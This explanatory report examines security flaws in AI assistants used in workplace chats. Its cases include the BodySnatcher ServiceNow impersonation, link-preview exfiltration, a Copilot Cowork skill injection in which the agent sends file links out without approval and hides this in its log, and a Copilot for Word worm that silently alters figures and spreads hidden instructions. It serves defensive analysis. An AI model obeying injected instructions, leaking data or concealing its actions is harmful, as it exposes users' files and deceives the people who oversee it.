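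They use it to argue that the wording of a request cannot show whether it is legitimate. Alice's manager might also send an email asking for the project's revenue. The difference is who will receive the answer, and a filter that looks for hostile phrases does not check that. A filter on outgoing text has a similar weakness, because "7 May" looks like a date.

Under the proposed rule, the system would detect that Bob isn't allowed to read the revenue file, and would either leave the file out or ask Alice about it. Alice could answer that question well much more easily than a request to approve the draft, because it would mention a confidential file instead of a date in May.

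The same attack can work in a shared document. Bob hides instructions in the text, Alice asks the assistant to improve a paragraph, and the assistant adds details from Alice's files. Bob reads them the next time he opens the document. The rule would therefore have to cover everyone with read access to the document, including people who have never opened it.

### Which part Microsoft has deployed

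The deployment that Bhatt and colleagues report, Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning, does not apply the retrieval rule. It lets a company fine-tune a model (train it further) on the company's own documents. The fine-tuned model may reveal the contents of those documents to anyone who uses it, so Bhatt and colleagues give a person access to the model only if that person is allowed to read every document in the training set.

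To find suitable documents and users, the method draws a graph with documents on one side and people or groups on the other, and a line wherever someone has access. It looks for a biclique, a selection in which every chosen person has a line to every chosen document. Finding the biclique with the most lines is NP-complete, so an exact search can take far too long for a large company. The method instead uses a shortcut that starts from existing access lists. For each list, it collects all the documents that everyone on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read them all. It keeps the resulting biclique with the most lines.

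Training a model on company documents always requires a compromise between what it is trained on and who may use it. A model for the whole company can be trained only on documents that everyone may read, which may leave out most of what would make it useful. Adding the finance department's files would restrict the model to people with access to all of those files.

Retrieval under the rule has the same drawback. Ana's assistant would lose access to 98% of her files whenever it answered in the warehouse channel. If Bob works for another company, a reply to him could use little beyond his correspondence with Alice, unless she consented to more.

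The rule also depends on correct permissions, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that access lists change and can be wrong. The rule protects only confidentiality, so the assistant can still repeat a false delivery date that Carla has put in one of the 25 common files.

### The case for filters and human review

File permissions only roughly match what people may know. Ana can tell the channel that the warehouse will open in June, although the date comes from a board paper that Ben cannot open. Project managers routinely pass on such facts, and the company expects them to. A supplier may have signed a contract and kept a copy but lack permission to open the buyer's copy. In both cases, unless someone gave consent, the strict rule would withhold information that nobody needs to protect.

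A person can judge these cases. If Ana sees the answer before it is posted to the channel, she can approve the date and reject a paragraph about the budget. Filters can catch more obvious problems, such as a credit card number in an answer or a known form of injection in a message. They will miss some attacks, but companies still use email even though spam filters miss some too.

Bhatt and colleagues reply that such defences sometimes fail, so a persistent attacker has a chance of succeeding. Their email attack is also a good argument against relying on review, since Alice reads the draft and approves it.

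Review seems more useful against accidental oversharing than against a deliberate attack. Ana knows that salaries are confidential and will probably recognise them in an answer, but she can't be expected to spot a number disguised as a date. In a channel with only employees, where carelessness is the more likely problem, asking Ana may be a reasonable compromise. The strict rule is more attractive once an outsider joins, because that person can plant the text and read the answer.

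### Whose permissions do channel assistants use?

Microsoft's current products mainly rely on review. *Introducing Teams Mode for Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Herskowitz, 2025) announced in October that users could add Copilot to group chats. Microsoft still describes the feature as a preview and says that Copilot answers using the asker's data. Copilot posts the answer directly if it used only the web or sources that everyone in the chat can open. Otherwise, the asker first sees the answer privately and can approve or reject it. If the asker rejects it, the others see a message that Copilot could not share a response.

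This preview is close to the consent option Bhatt and colleagues describe, except that the asker approves the answer after the model has read the restricted sources. The asker could therefore approve an answer without noticing that an attack has hidden a number in a date.

Herskowitz also wrote that Copilot would ask before sharing answers that might refer to its personal memory of the asker. A reader commented under the announcement that Copilot had posted such information without asking. Nobody seems to have confirmed the reader's report.

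Teams has a second assistant, Channel Agent, which was also still in preview in Microsoft's 2026 documentation. It answers from a channel's messages, files and meetings. Microsoft says that it does not use files the asker cannot open, and that if other readers may lack access, it prompts the asker to choose whether to share the answer.

Channel Agent handles meetings more loosely. It writes a summary from the transcript, and users have 24 hours to approve or reject it. If nobody responds, the agent adds the summary to its knowledge and can use it to help channel members who had no access to the meeting. Bhatt and colleagues would instead require explicit consent. Microsoft's *How Channel Agent works* also warns that the agent may gather and share context across information barriers, the settings some companies use to stop certain departments from communicating with each other.

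Microsoft is much stricter with outsiders, and Channel Agent does not work in channels that include guests or external users. Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Channel Agent Brings AI Interactions to Teams Channels* (2026) describes a test in which the agent declined to answer for this reason. The article calls the restriction "just silly", because the organisations most likely to buy Copilot licences are often the ones that work with guests. This is a fair complaint about usefulness, but the restriction prevents Carla from planting text for the agent and reading its answer in the same channel.

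Slack members can now tag Slackbot into a channel, where Slack describes it as "grounded across every public channel you have access to". Here "you" means the person who tagged it. Most employees can open all of those channels anyway, but guests usually cannot. Slack does not explain on its product page whether Slackbot changes its answer when a guest is present.

In channels, Claude Tag uses its own accounts instead of the asker's. Administrators attach credentials and tools to a channel, a workspace or the whole organisation, and anyone Claude answers in the channel can use them. This avoids exposing Ana's private files to Ben, but it has the same drawback as the service accounts that some MCP tools use. Anthropic says that, by default, Claude does not answer in channels that include guests. Administrators can also choose a "Channel only" setting, which stops Claude from inheriting tools,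 instructions and memory from the rest of the organisation.

If a guest joins during a conversation, that setting makes Claude restart with less access the next time an employee writes in the thread. The restart matters because the earlier conversation may contain text from files the guest cannot open, and checking only new lookups would leave that text in the model's context.

"Channel only" gives little protection against text that guests write. Claude can read guests' messages as context even when they are not addressed to it. Guests cannot approve Claude's requests for permission to use a tool, but they can ask it to change the channel's saved notes, which it may use in later conversations. Anthropic explains that Claude may also reply to employees' messages that do not mention it, so it can read the channel and answer without an employee asking it a question.

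Glean, a company that sells workplace search, comes closest to the strict rule with its Public Mode. Glean says replies in this mode use only content that anyone in the organisation can open. The replies may miss recent changes, because Glean does not fetch live content that depends on one user's access. According to Glean's *Frequently asked questions*, it does not respond in channels with external parties, where some readers would not have access to content that is open to all employees.

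| Assistant | Whose access it uses | What limits an answer to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in a Teams group chat | The asker's | The asker must approve answers from sources that others cannot open |
| Channel Agent in Teams | The channel's own content, and the asker's rights for files | The asker must approve sharing if others may lack access; no answers with outsiders in the channel |
| Slackbot in a Slack channel | The asker's | Slack describes it as drawing on public channels |
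| Claude Tag in a Slack channel | Its own accounts, set up by administrators | It does not search private channels; off by default where guests are present |
| Glean in Public Mode | Access that everyone in the organisation has | It uses no restricted or live content |

Other suppliers leave more of the work to the customer. Workato's *Channel support* warns that everyone in a channel may see what the assistant retrieves, and tells customers to choose sources that suit that audience.

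### Guests and external users in Teams

Teams has two kinds of outsider. A guest has an account in the host organisation's directory and can open the channels and files that the host allows. An external user stays in their own tenant and can chat, call and join meetings, but cannot open the team's files. Downing explains this distinction in *B2B Guest Access Creates an Unprotected Attack Vector*, a November 2025 article for the security firm Ontinue.

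Carla is therefore a guest. An external user in a group chat can also write text and read answers there, but cannot edit the host's files. Apart from account linking, which determines which user a connected application treats each as, guests and external users differ mainly in how many places they can write.

An employee can also accept an invitation to become a guest in another organization's tenant. Downing points out that the host tenant's security settings then protect the employee, rather than the employer's. These settings are part of Microsoft Defender for Office 365, which checks links and attachments and can remove harmful messages after delivery.

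An attacker could set up a cheap tenant without Defender and invite an employee to chat. Microsoft sends the invitation, so it passes the usual checks for forged email. Once the employee accepts, the conversation takes place in the attacker's tenant, where the attacker can send phishing links or malware without alerting the employer's security team. Downing describes how such an attack would work but reports no victims. Underhill (2025), in *Microsoft Teams Guest Access Creates a Hidden Security Risk*, and Downing both attribute the problem to the design of guest access rather than a software flaw.

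The finding concerns phishing and malware, but the same boundary matters for assistants. If the host has an assistant in the channel, the host's administrators decide what it can read and do. When a guest from another company discusses prices there, the host's assistant receives that text, and the rules the guest's employer set for its own Copilot do not apply.

Downing was especially worried about "Chat with anyone", a new feature that lets users start a Teams chat with any email address. The article said it was on by default in all tenants and due for worldwide release in January 2026. Microsoft's notice, reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft Teams*, limited the preview to small and medium-sized businesses with certain licences. On 8 May 2026 Microsoft added that it was not releasing the feature "at this time".

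That makes unsolicited invitations harder to send, but people can still send ordinary guest invitations. Switching off "Chat with anyone" would only have stopped a company's own employees from sending such invitations, and they could still have received them. Downing recommends using Microsoft's cross-tenant access settings to block guest collaboration by default and allow it only with organisations the company trusts.

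## How does the application know who is speaking through Teams or Slack?

Rules about what Ana, Ben and Carla may read only work if the assistant knows which of them is writing. When Ana uses Teams to ask a ServiceNow assistant about a new laptop, ServiceNow has to check that the request really comes from Teams and use account linking to confirm that Ana wrote it.

Without the first check, any outsider can pose as Teams. Without the second, the application can confirm only that a message came from someone in the company's chat. It must then either give everyone the same rights or accept whatever name comes with the message. If it accepts the name, a trainee could pose as the head of HR and ask about salaries.

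The second check often depends on the first. Many applications take the employee's name from the message and accept it only because a trusted service sent it. Anyone who can impersonate that service can fill in any employee's name.

Identifying the speaker is easiest in Microsoft's own products, because Teams and the agents built with Copilot Studio can use the same employee directory. According to Microsoft, with the standard setting an employee in Teams usually doesn't have to sign in to the agent, since Teams has already identified them. Support for group chats came later, when Microsoft's *MC1171846* (2025) announced that from November 2025 bots there could also request a participant's Entra ID sign-in, with a private prompt for anyone who had not yet installed the app or given consent.

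### BodySnatcher: one secret for every customer

In October 2025 Aaron Costello reported an attack on ServiceNow in which both checks failed. The attack, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher, let someone without a ServiceNow account act as any user, including an administrator, if they knew that user's email address.

The attack went through Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot, and the interface that lets it answer in Teams and Slack. All outside integrations can send messages to the same address at a customer's installation. For each integration, ServiceNow keeps a record called a provider, which specifies how to check the integration's identity and how to match its users to ServiceNow accounts. When ServiceNow opened Virtual Agent to AI agents, it added providers so that outside agents could hand tasks to ServiceNow's own.

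The new providers verified an integration with a fixed password, and ServiceNow had shipped the same password to every customer. Anyone who obtained it could pass the first check at any company where these providers were active. An attacker did not need access to the company's Teams or Slack, because the request only had to look like one from an approved integration.

Knowing the secret gave the attacker no rights by itself, because ServiceNow still treated them as an unknown outsider. The second fault was in account linking. The providers automatically linked a new chat user to a ServiceNow account and required only the account's email address. They did not require a password or multi-factor authentication, a further proof of identity such as a code from a phone app. The linking bypassed the company's usual login system, however strict its rules were.

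### What the AI agent added

With these two faults alone, a stranger could message Virtual Agent as the administrator but could not do much. Virtual Agent can only follow "topics", which are fixed procedures that a developer has defined, such as filing a ticket. ServiceNow also sent the replies to an address set in advance, so the attacker never saw them.

At this stage, Costello could at most have a message passed to a human support worker, and it would appear to come from the administrator. AppOmni considers that risk relatively minimal, partly because the conversation was one-way. This may understate the risk, because the message in AppOmni's own example asks the support worker to create an account for a contractor and then close the chat, which requires no conversation.

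An AI agent made the attack much more powerful. The official interface for outside agents required a ServiceNow account, but it only converted each request into Virtual Agent's format and put it in Virtual Agent's queue, where a special topic started the agent. Costello found that an attacker could start the same topic through the chat interface with just the shared secret and an email address.

ServiceNow shipped an example agent with its Now Assist AI Agents application that could create records in any table. ServiceNow stores user accounts and role assignments as records, so the agent could create an administrator if it was acting for someone with the right to do so. Costello, writing as the administrator, told it to create a new user and give that user the administrator role. Costello then set a password for the new account through the ordinary "Forgot Password" page and logged in. The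 attack required little knowledge of the victim's system, because the agent and the role had the same internal identifiers at every customer.

The tool for creating records ran in supervised mode, so the agent asked for confirmation before each of the two steps. AppOmni had recommended this mode against second-order prompt injection, in which the real administrator sees the request and may notice that something is wrong. In BodySnatcher, the attacker impersonates the administrator. Costello could not see the requests but waited a few seconds and sent an approval each time, which worked because the system could not tell who was approving.

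In BodySnatcher, the agent received a request in the place reserved for the user, on behalf of an account with the necessary rights, and carried it out correctly. The attack involved no prompt injection, so a model that resisted every injected instruction would also have carried out the request.

Requiring everyone to log in through the company's login system would not have been a reliable defence either. AppOmni points out that an attacker could have told the agent to enable another login method or to create an interface that needed no login.

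### Agents that nobody had published

Costello's work also showed that a ServiceNow agent could run without being deployed to a channel with Now Assist enabled. It only had to be active, and the person calling it had to have the necessary permissions. According to AppOmni, people generally thought that such a deployment was required outside testing. A company could therefore have built an agent as an experiment, decided against offering it in Teams, and still left it accessible to an outsider.

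Unused agents are easily forgotten because nobody complains about them. Costello told TechInformed that when a flaw like this appears, every existing agent "becomes a potential weapon", including dormant ones. AppOmni advises customers to deactivate or delete agents they no longer use. ServiceNow's administration software can list agents idle for more than 90 days.

### The repair, and what the logs could show

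AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the secrets and removing the example agent. The public record followed on 12 January 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) rates the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3, and describes it in ServiceNow's words as one that lets an outsider impersonate a user. The description does not mention an agent.

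Customers who run ServiceNow on their own machines had to install the update. AppOmni writes that cloud customers did not need to do anything, but in the record ServiceNow also mentions updates supplied to hosted customers with "unique configurations".

ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw before ServiceNow fixed it, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, and CISA's assessment in the public record also lists exploitation as "none". But such an attack would have been hard to spot, because conversation logs do not show whether someone has impersonated the user, Costello told TechInformed. An investigator would have to notice in a different log that the request came from an unusual network address, or wonder why a new account had an outside email address.

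Costello also told TechInformed that all customers were at risk, which is broader than the evidence supports. The record lists only certain versions of two ServiceNow applications, and according to AppOmni's own article, the danger was limited to installations where the new providers were active.

AppOmni calls the repairs "point-in-time fixes" because customers and other suppliers may have built integrations with the same weaknesses. The warning is reasonable, since replacing a secret does not fix an integration that accepts an email address as proof of identity.

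### Agents that lend out their maker's access

BodySnatcher depended on mistakes by the software maker. In Microsoft Copilot Studio, an employee can let other people use their access rights by changing one setting.

The person who builds an agent there is its "maker". A tool that lets the agent look things up in ServiceNow needs a ServiceNow account. The maker can have each user sign in with their own account or use the maker's account for everyone. Microsoft (2026) warns in an article on common mistakes that using the maker's account gives every user of the agent the maker's permissions. Even if Teams has correctly identified the user, the tool presents the maker's credentials to ServiceNow.

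Makers often have an innocent reason for letting an agent use their credentials. Duffy (2026) described on a Microsoft forum an agent meant to give colleagues ServiceNow data through Copilot or Teams. Duffy had read-only access and thought that was sufficient for the agent. A suggestion from Microsoft's side did not work, and a coworker eventually told Duffy about maker-provided credentials. The data may have been harmless, but this setting lets the maker decide who sees ServiceNow data, which would otherwise be up to whoever manages ServiceNow accounts.

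Suppose Ana builds an agent for the warehouse project, gives it a tool that searches the project's files with her credentials, and shares it with Ben and Carla. Carla can open only 40 files herself, but even without attacking the system, she can now ask questions of a tool that may search all 1,200 files Ana can open. If the tool can also edit files, Carla can change documents she cannot open herself, and the log may well record the changes as Ana's.

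The damage depends on the tool, since one restricted to a single list of delivery dates exposes only that list. But the maker's rights apply even when the maker is away, so if Ana made the tool, she may be on holiday when it gives others an answer from restricted sources. In the group chats where Copilot uses the asker's rights, Ana at least sees such an answer before the others do.

Carla can use such an agent in Teams because she is a guest, though Microsoft says guests must first log in to the organisation's tenant. Someone who stays in another tenant cannot use the agent this way, because Copilot Studio does not support cross-tenant access. To let them in, the agent's maker must choose a different form of sign-in or switch sign-in off.

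Switching off sign-in lets anyone with the link talk to the agent. Microsoft's help page on sign-in says that such an agent can only reach public information, but its article on common mistakes warns that the agent's tools and knowledge sources might reveal internal information. The article gives the example of a support employee who connects a help desk agent to an internal database, then turns off sign-in because the agent is "only" for colleagues. The warning seems safer to follow, at least for tools that use the credentials of the agent's maker, since visitors then don't need their own account.

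### What Copilot Studio now does by default

By default, a new Copilot Studio agent requires users to sign in with a Microsoft account, runs tools with each user's own credentials, and is not shared with anyone. If the maker turns off sign-in, sets tools to use the maker's credentials or shares the agent with the whole organisation, Microsoft's security scan shows a warning before publication, but the maker can still publish.

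The article on common mistakes contradicts itself about whose credentials tools use by default. It says they use the user's, but also that makers may end up using their own credentials because this is the default for "certain tools", which it does not name. Administrators would therefore do better to check existing agents than to rely on the default.

Administrators can also block maker-provided credentials. The control that does this became generally available on 25 August 2026, according to a notice reproduced by itelio, but it is off by default. Once it is on, every tool in the affected agents immediately requires users to sign in as themselves. The block covers automated workflows that an agent uses as tools, so a maker can't avoid it by putting the credentials in a workflow.

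An agent that runs every night, or whenever a new order arrives, has no user who could sign in. Microsoft warns that such agents fail when the block is on, so companies that want them must either exempt some agents or give the tools a service account.

Microsoft's *Share agents with other users* recommends such a shared account as one option when an agent works for the person who built it but not for their colleagues. The shared account avoids tying the agent to one employee's mailbox and files, but someone has to limit the account to what the least privileged user is allowed to see.

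Two newer controls were still previews when Microsoft described them. According to another notice copied by itelio, one began on 24 July 2026 and stops makers from sharing agents that rely on unsafe credentials. The other lets administrators require sign-in for all agents in an environment, where a company keeps a group of agents and their data. Microsoft says a published agent that breaks the new rule stops responding until someone corrects it.

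Old agents are a problem here too. Microsoft notes that users can still call a published agent that has been idle for weeks, and that an old tool with its maker's credentials might still carry out privileged actions. An agent can also keep running after its maker has left the company, with no one responsible for it.

### Four remedies

A stronger login would have stopped BodySnatcher, but it wouldn't fix the problem with maker-provided credentials, where Carla logs in correctly and still receives Ana's rights.

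| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in when linking accounts | A stranger becoming an employee by supplying an email address | Misuse of a chat account that is already linked; tools that use the maker's credentials |
| A separate secret for each customer | A secret from one company working at all the others | Theft of one company's secret; linking by email address alone |
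| Short-lived tokens | Use of a stolen token long after the theft | Use before it expires; theft of the means to renew it |
| A separate identity for each agent | Uncertainty about which agent acted; having to disable many agents to stop one | Impersonation of the person asking; rights that are too broad |

Requiring users to sign in when their accounts are linked would have helped most against BodySnatcher. AppOmni says multi-factor authentication would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage, before any agent was involved. ServiceNow lets customers require it for any provider, but the setting works only if the provider's linking script also carries out the check. An administrator who changes only the setting could wrongly believe the company is protected.

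If each customer had had its own secret, a stolen secret would have worked against only that customer. AppOmni reports that ServiceNow replaced the secrets but does not mention whether each customer now has its own. Even with separate secrets, an attacker who stole one could have used BodySnatcher to impersonate any user at that company.

Tokens like those from Microsoft's bot service improve on a fixed secret because they expire and can specify their intended recipient. When a user's token for a connected service expires or the service revokes it, Copilot Studio prompts the user to grant access again, according to Microsoft's *Configuring end user authentication*. A thief can still use a token while it is valid, as happened in 2025 with tokens stolen from the sales chatbot Drift.

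### What a separate identity does for an agent

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent an identity, with its own entry in the company's directory. Copilot Studio has created these entries automatically for new agents since 18 March 2026, unless the organisation has opted out. The agent uses this identity to prove to Teams and other services which agent it is.

This mainly helps administrators, who can see which agents exist, find an agent's actions in the logs under its own name, and set conditions for its access, much as they would for an employee. Microsoft says they can also shut down a whole class of agents at once by disabling the template behind it. Some of these controls require additional licences.

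The credentials are also better protected. Microsoft states that nobody at the customer, including administrators, can generate a token in the agent's name. Some administrators could do so with the older type of identity, although those tokens gave no access to customer data.

Giving an agent its own identity does not change how it signs in, and a tool's credentials are a separate setting. If Ana's agent had its own identity, the logs could show that it had called the tool, but the tool could still search Ana's files on Carla's behalf. An agent identity also would not have exposed BodySnatcher, in which a real agent worked for an attacker impersonating an administrator.

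Many older agents still lack such an identity. Microsoft's migration guide says that customers cannot convert them and must build replacements by hand, including their connections and channels. The guide advises against rebuilding heavily used agents, because the change could interrupt work, and recommends waiting for an automatic method. Until that method is available, some of the most heavily used agents will be among those with the weakest oversight.

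The new identities also introduced a flaw in the *Agent ID Administrator* role, which is documented as letting employees manage only agents' identities. In February 2026, researchers at the identity security firm Silverfort found that someone with this role could also take over the identities of unrelated programs. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes how a test user made themselves the owner of such an identity, added a new credential and logged in as the program. The program had the highest administrator role in the tenant, so the test user gained that role's powers.

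According to Silverfort, the flaw probably arose because Microsoft built agent identities on the same kind of directory entry that ordinary programs use, and the permission check did not distinguish between the two. An attacker would first have needed an account with the new role, which few organisations had assigned. But about 99% of the tenants Silverfort examined contained at least one program with privileged rights. Microsoft completed the fix on 9 April 2026, and the role can no longer change the owners of identities that do not belong to agents.

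## What happens when the assistant's replies are previewed, sent or saved?

Once the application has established that Ana is asking, the assistant writes an answer, which other software then handles. Slack may fetch a preview of a link in the answer, Outlook may send the answer as an email, and Word may save it in a report that a colleague later gives to another assistant. Developers designed these features mainly for text written by people.

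### A link that leaks before anyone clicks it

When someone posts a web address in Slack, Slack requests the page from the server that hosts it and shows the title, and often a picture, under the message. This is a link preview, which developers also call unfurling. By default, Slack also previews addresses that apps post, including apps that pass on a language model's answers.

Suppose Ana asks an assistant in Slack to compare the warehouse budget with the prices on a builder's website, and the site contains an attacker's instructions. The model follows them and adds a link to its reply that points to the attacker's server and has the budget figure at the end of the address. Slack requests that address to make the preview, and the attacker finds the figure in the server's log. Ana may notice the strange link, but by then Slack has already sent the figure to the attacker's server.

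EchoLeak had to go through Teams because the employee's browser would load images only from approved servers. A Slack preview can skip that step because Slack's own servers make the request, and previews would be of little use if they worked only for sites approved in advance.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger warned about this in August 2024 in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, published on Embrace The Red. Rehberger posted a link through a Slack app and found a request from Slack's preview software in the web server's log. In a short note on the article, published under the same title, Willison (2024) admitted not having thought of this route before.

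### Which assistants and chat apps leaked

In February 2026 PromptArmor invited the public to try the attack on their own assistants. Its *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains how it collected the results. Each tester had an assistant post a link to PromptArmor's test site in a chat app. If the app fetched a preview, the site recorded the request, the data in the address and the name of the preview software, such as Slack's or Telegram's. The tester could then "claim" the record by reporting which assistant had written the link. Testers could also report assistants that had not caused a preview.

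The pairing that PromptArmor discusses in detail is OpenClaw, an AI agent that was very popular at the time, with the chat app Telegram. This pairing leaked with the default settings. The firm's later guide, *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), also cites the test as an example of a leak through a Microsoft 365 Copilot product, but doesn't name the product.

The site's records are good evidence that a particular chat app fetched an address, because preview software normally identifies itself. But the site relies on the tester to say which assistant was involved, and the tester could have named the wrong product or forgotten a setting they had changed. The number of records also depends on how many people tried each pairing of assistant and app, so a popular assistant will have more recorded leaks than a less popular one with the same weakness.

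Reports that nothing leaked are weaker still, because there is no record to check. The assistant may have declined to write the link, or the tester may have made a mistake. PromptArmor also measured only whether a preview followed once the assistant had written the link, not how often an attacker could get it to write one. The results can therefore show that a pairing is capable of leaking, but they are a poor basis for ranking products.

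### Turning previews off

In Slack, an app's developer can turn off previews for each message the app posts by setting `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false. Links that colleagues post keep their previews. For OpenClaw in Telegram, the person running the agent can turn off previews by setting `linkPreview` to false in the Telegram section of the agent's configuration file. According to PromptArmor, its test site then no longer receives data.

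Teams has a broader setting, `AllowUrlPreviews`, in the messaging policies that administrators assign to users. It is on in a sample policy that Petri reproduces. Turning it off also removes previews from links that people send each other, and an administrator would still have to test whether it covers messages from bots.

None of these settings removes the link, so an employee can still leak the data by clicking it, as in the Slack AI attack of 2024.

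PromptArmor wants chat platforms to offer a preview setting for individual chats or channels, so that a company could switch previews off only where an assistant takes part. At present, the protection works only if the platform provides a setting and the assistant's developer knows about it and uses it.

### Copilot Cowork sends its user a message

Some assistants send messages themselves. Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for longer tasks in Microsoft 365, can send email, post in Teams, schedule meetings and edit files with the employee's permissions. Microsoft released it to all organisations in June 2026 after a three-month preview, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Announces General Availability of Copilot Cowork Following Successful Preview* (2026).

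Before it takes a sensitive action, Cowork is supposed to show the employee what it intends to do and wait for approval. Microsoft's *Application card* for the product calls this its "primary safety mechanism" and lists sending emails and posting messages among the sensitive actions.

In May 2026 PromptArmor published an attack in which Cowork sent a message without asking. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes these steps:

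1. The employee finds a "skill" online and adds it to Cowork. A skill is a text file that tells Cowork how to do a certain kind of work. This one had 81 lines, and five of them contained the attack.
2. The employee asks Cowork to review what they worked on that week, and Cowork uses the skill.
3. Cowork follows the five lines and obtains download links for the employee's files. Anyone who has such a link can download the file without logging in.
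4. Cowork sends the employee a recap in Teams. It contains images whose addresses point to the attacker's server and include the download links.
5. The employee opens the message. Teams requests the images, which delivers the links to the attacker, who downloads the files.

The attack also worked through Outlook, whose messages can load outside images in the same way. It succeeded in all five trials, and the wording of the employee's request didn't matter as long as Cowork used the skill.

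Cowork normally chooses between two of Anthropic's models. When the researchers set it to use only Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two, the same five lines worked and more documents leaked. The model had searched more thoroughly and included every document from the employee's earlier Cowork sessions that week.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, whereas 6,000 emails in the public challenge failed to get a secret out of an assistant running on Opus 4.6. Part of the difference is probably that PromptArmor's injection was in a skill, which the employee had installed to give the model instructions, rather than in an email for it to read. PromptArmor says that the injection could also come from web pages or connected tools, but all five trials used the skill file. The trials are strong evidence that Cowork's messages could carry data out, but weaker evidence about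 how easily a stranger's email could make Cowork write such a message.

The attack is not zero-click either, because the employee adds the attacker's file and later opens a message. Opening a recap they have just requested is reasonable, but adding the skill is riskier, and Microsoft warns users that it does not validate the skills they create.

### Why a rule about recipients missed the leak

Cowork skipped the approval because the only recipient was the employee. Microsoft's preview documentation did not mention this exception, and PromptArmor found that users had no setting to change it.

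The exception had been visible for at least a month. In an April post on a Microsoft forum, *Cowork can't send emails?*, VirginiaH1 (2026) reported that a test email to the user's own address had gone out while emails to other people got stuck waiting for approval. Cowork suggested that messages to oneself "appear to be auto-approved". A model's account of its own software is poor evidence, but this one matches what PromptArmor later found.

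Few people would keep using an agent that asked permission for every reminder, and a recap sent to Ana contains nothing she couldn't already read. But the exception relies on the recipient list including everyone who will get the data. That is true of plain text. When a message contains outside images, opening it also contacts the servers that host them, and those servers do not appear in the "To" field.

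The strict rule that Bhatt and colleagues propose for shared chats could fail in the same way. It checks whether every participant may read the source files, and here the only participant is the files' owner. To catch the leak, the system would have to count the image server as a recipient, or hold back any message containing an image from an outside server, regardless of who the message is for.

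PromptArmor presented the problem as a consequence of Cowork's design and published it to warn users. Microsoft does not appear to have replied in public. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, which covers the product after its preview, still describes approval for emails and Teams messages but does not mention messages to oneself, so it is unclear whether the exception remains. In August Microsoft fixed a separate flaw in the environment where Cowork runs code, which PromptArmor described in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* (2026).

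Administrators can make the theft harder by blocking downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, which stops Cowork from obtaining the download links. But this is a serious inconvenience for employees, who can then view those files only in a browser and can't print them or open them in Word. Cowork can still read the files, so an attacker could presumably try to put passages from them into the image addresses instead.

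### Tasks that run while nobody is watching

An employee can ask Cowork to write a recap of the week every Friday, and Cowork will do so without further prompting. During the preview, Microsoft let each user have up to five of these scheduled prompts. When activating a prompt, the user could run it immediately and watch, or leave the first run to the schedule.

PromptArmor warns that running a task on a schedule makes an injection more dangerous because the attack repeats with nobody there to stop it. With the poisoned skill in place, each Friday's recap could send out links to that week's files, and the employee would only have to open the message. Watching the first run might not reveal the attack, because in PromptArmor's test, Cowork's record of its actions never displayed the harmful part of the message, even when the researchers expanded the entry.

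The danger also depends on what the task reads. Heil (2026), in *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions*, describes a conference demonstration about the new finance chief of a fast-food chain, who has Cowork summarise ten newsletters from a private Gmail account every morning without the IT department's knowledge. Strangers write those newsletters, and Cowork reads them on schedule with access to the finance chief's files.

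Since July 2026, events such as a matching email or a Teams message can also start Cowork tasks, according to Braintree (2026). Cowork proposes the automation, and the employee confirms it before it runs. After that, an outsider can choose when the agent starts work by sending a matching email. EchoLeak's attacker had to wait for an employee to ask Copilot a suitable question, and an event-driven task would remove that wait.

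Skills can make an attack last too. Cowork checks a OneDrive folder for skills at the start of every conversation, so a malicious skill affects each new conversation until someone deletes it. PromptArmor's guide points out that anyone who can write to an employee's OneDrive can put one there. It advises companies to have an administrator review skills before employees use them.

*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), published that August by the security firm Rubrik, found that a single malicious document could give an outsider continuing control of an employee's Copilot session.

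### Replies that carry data to an outsider

An assistant that drafts email can leak data in the draft, as in the meeting-date example, where Bob received a revenue figure. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found such a flaw in Copilot for Outlook. Hidden instructions in an external email could make Copilot insert internal material into a reply to the attacker, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*.

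The same flaw, CVE-2026-55145, could also make Copilot give the wrong times for appointments in a daily summary, or report that the organisation was under cyberattack because the email contained a made-up result from a security tool. Microsoft's fix works only if the customer has set Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, to flag senders from outside the organisation. A company that has not done so could wrongly assume it is already protected.

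### A report that passes the attack on

*Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 28 July 2026) showed that Copilot for Word could copy an attacker's instructions from one document into another, which could then affect a third.

The instructions were in small white text on a white page, so a reader could not see them. Copilot removes colours and font sizes before it passes a document to the model, so the model received them as ordinary text. One instruction was to change the document Copilot was writing, and in the demonstration Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report. The other was to add the instructions to the new document and hide them there. Copilot did both without telling the user.

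In Måløy's example, an employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised, and uses it as a source for a financial report. The report now contains false figures and the hidden text. A colleague uses it for another report, which then contains them too. The attack no longer depends on the original analysis, so deleting that file would not end it.

Like the false price increase, this attack works without any data leaving the company, so blocking images, links and previews would not stop it. An accountant would probably notice that every figure had halved, but might well miss a 3% change in one row.

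### What a user has to do for it to spread

Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* (2026) points out that Måløy did not show the instructions working when a person merely opened or shared an affected file. For the instructions to spread, an employee has to draft or edit a document with Copilot using that file as a source, then save the result where a colleague will use it the same way.

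TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* explains that Copilot can also find the affected file without the employee choosing it, by searching their OneDrive for relevant files. An employee who saved the market analysis in spring and forgot about it could start the chain in autumn by asking for a report on the same market.

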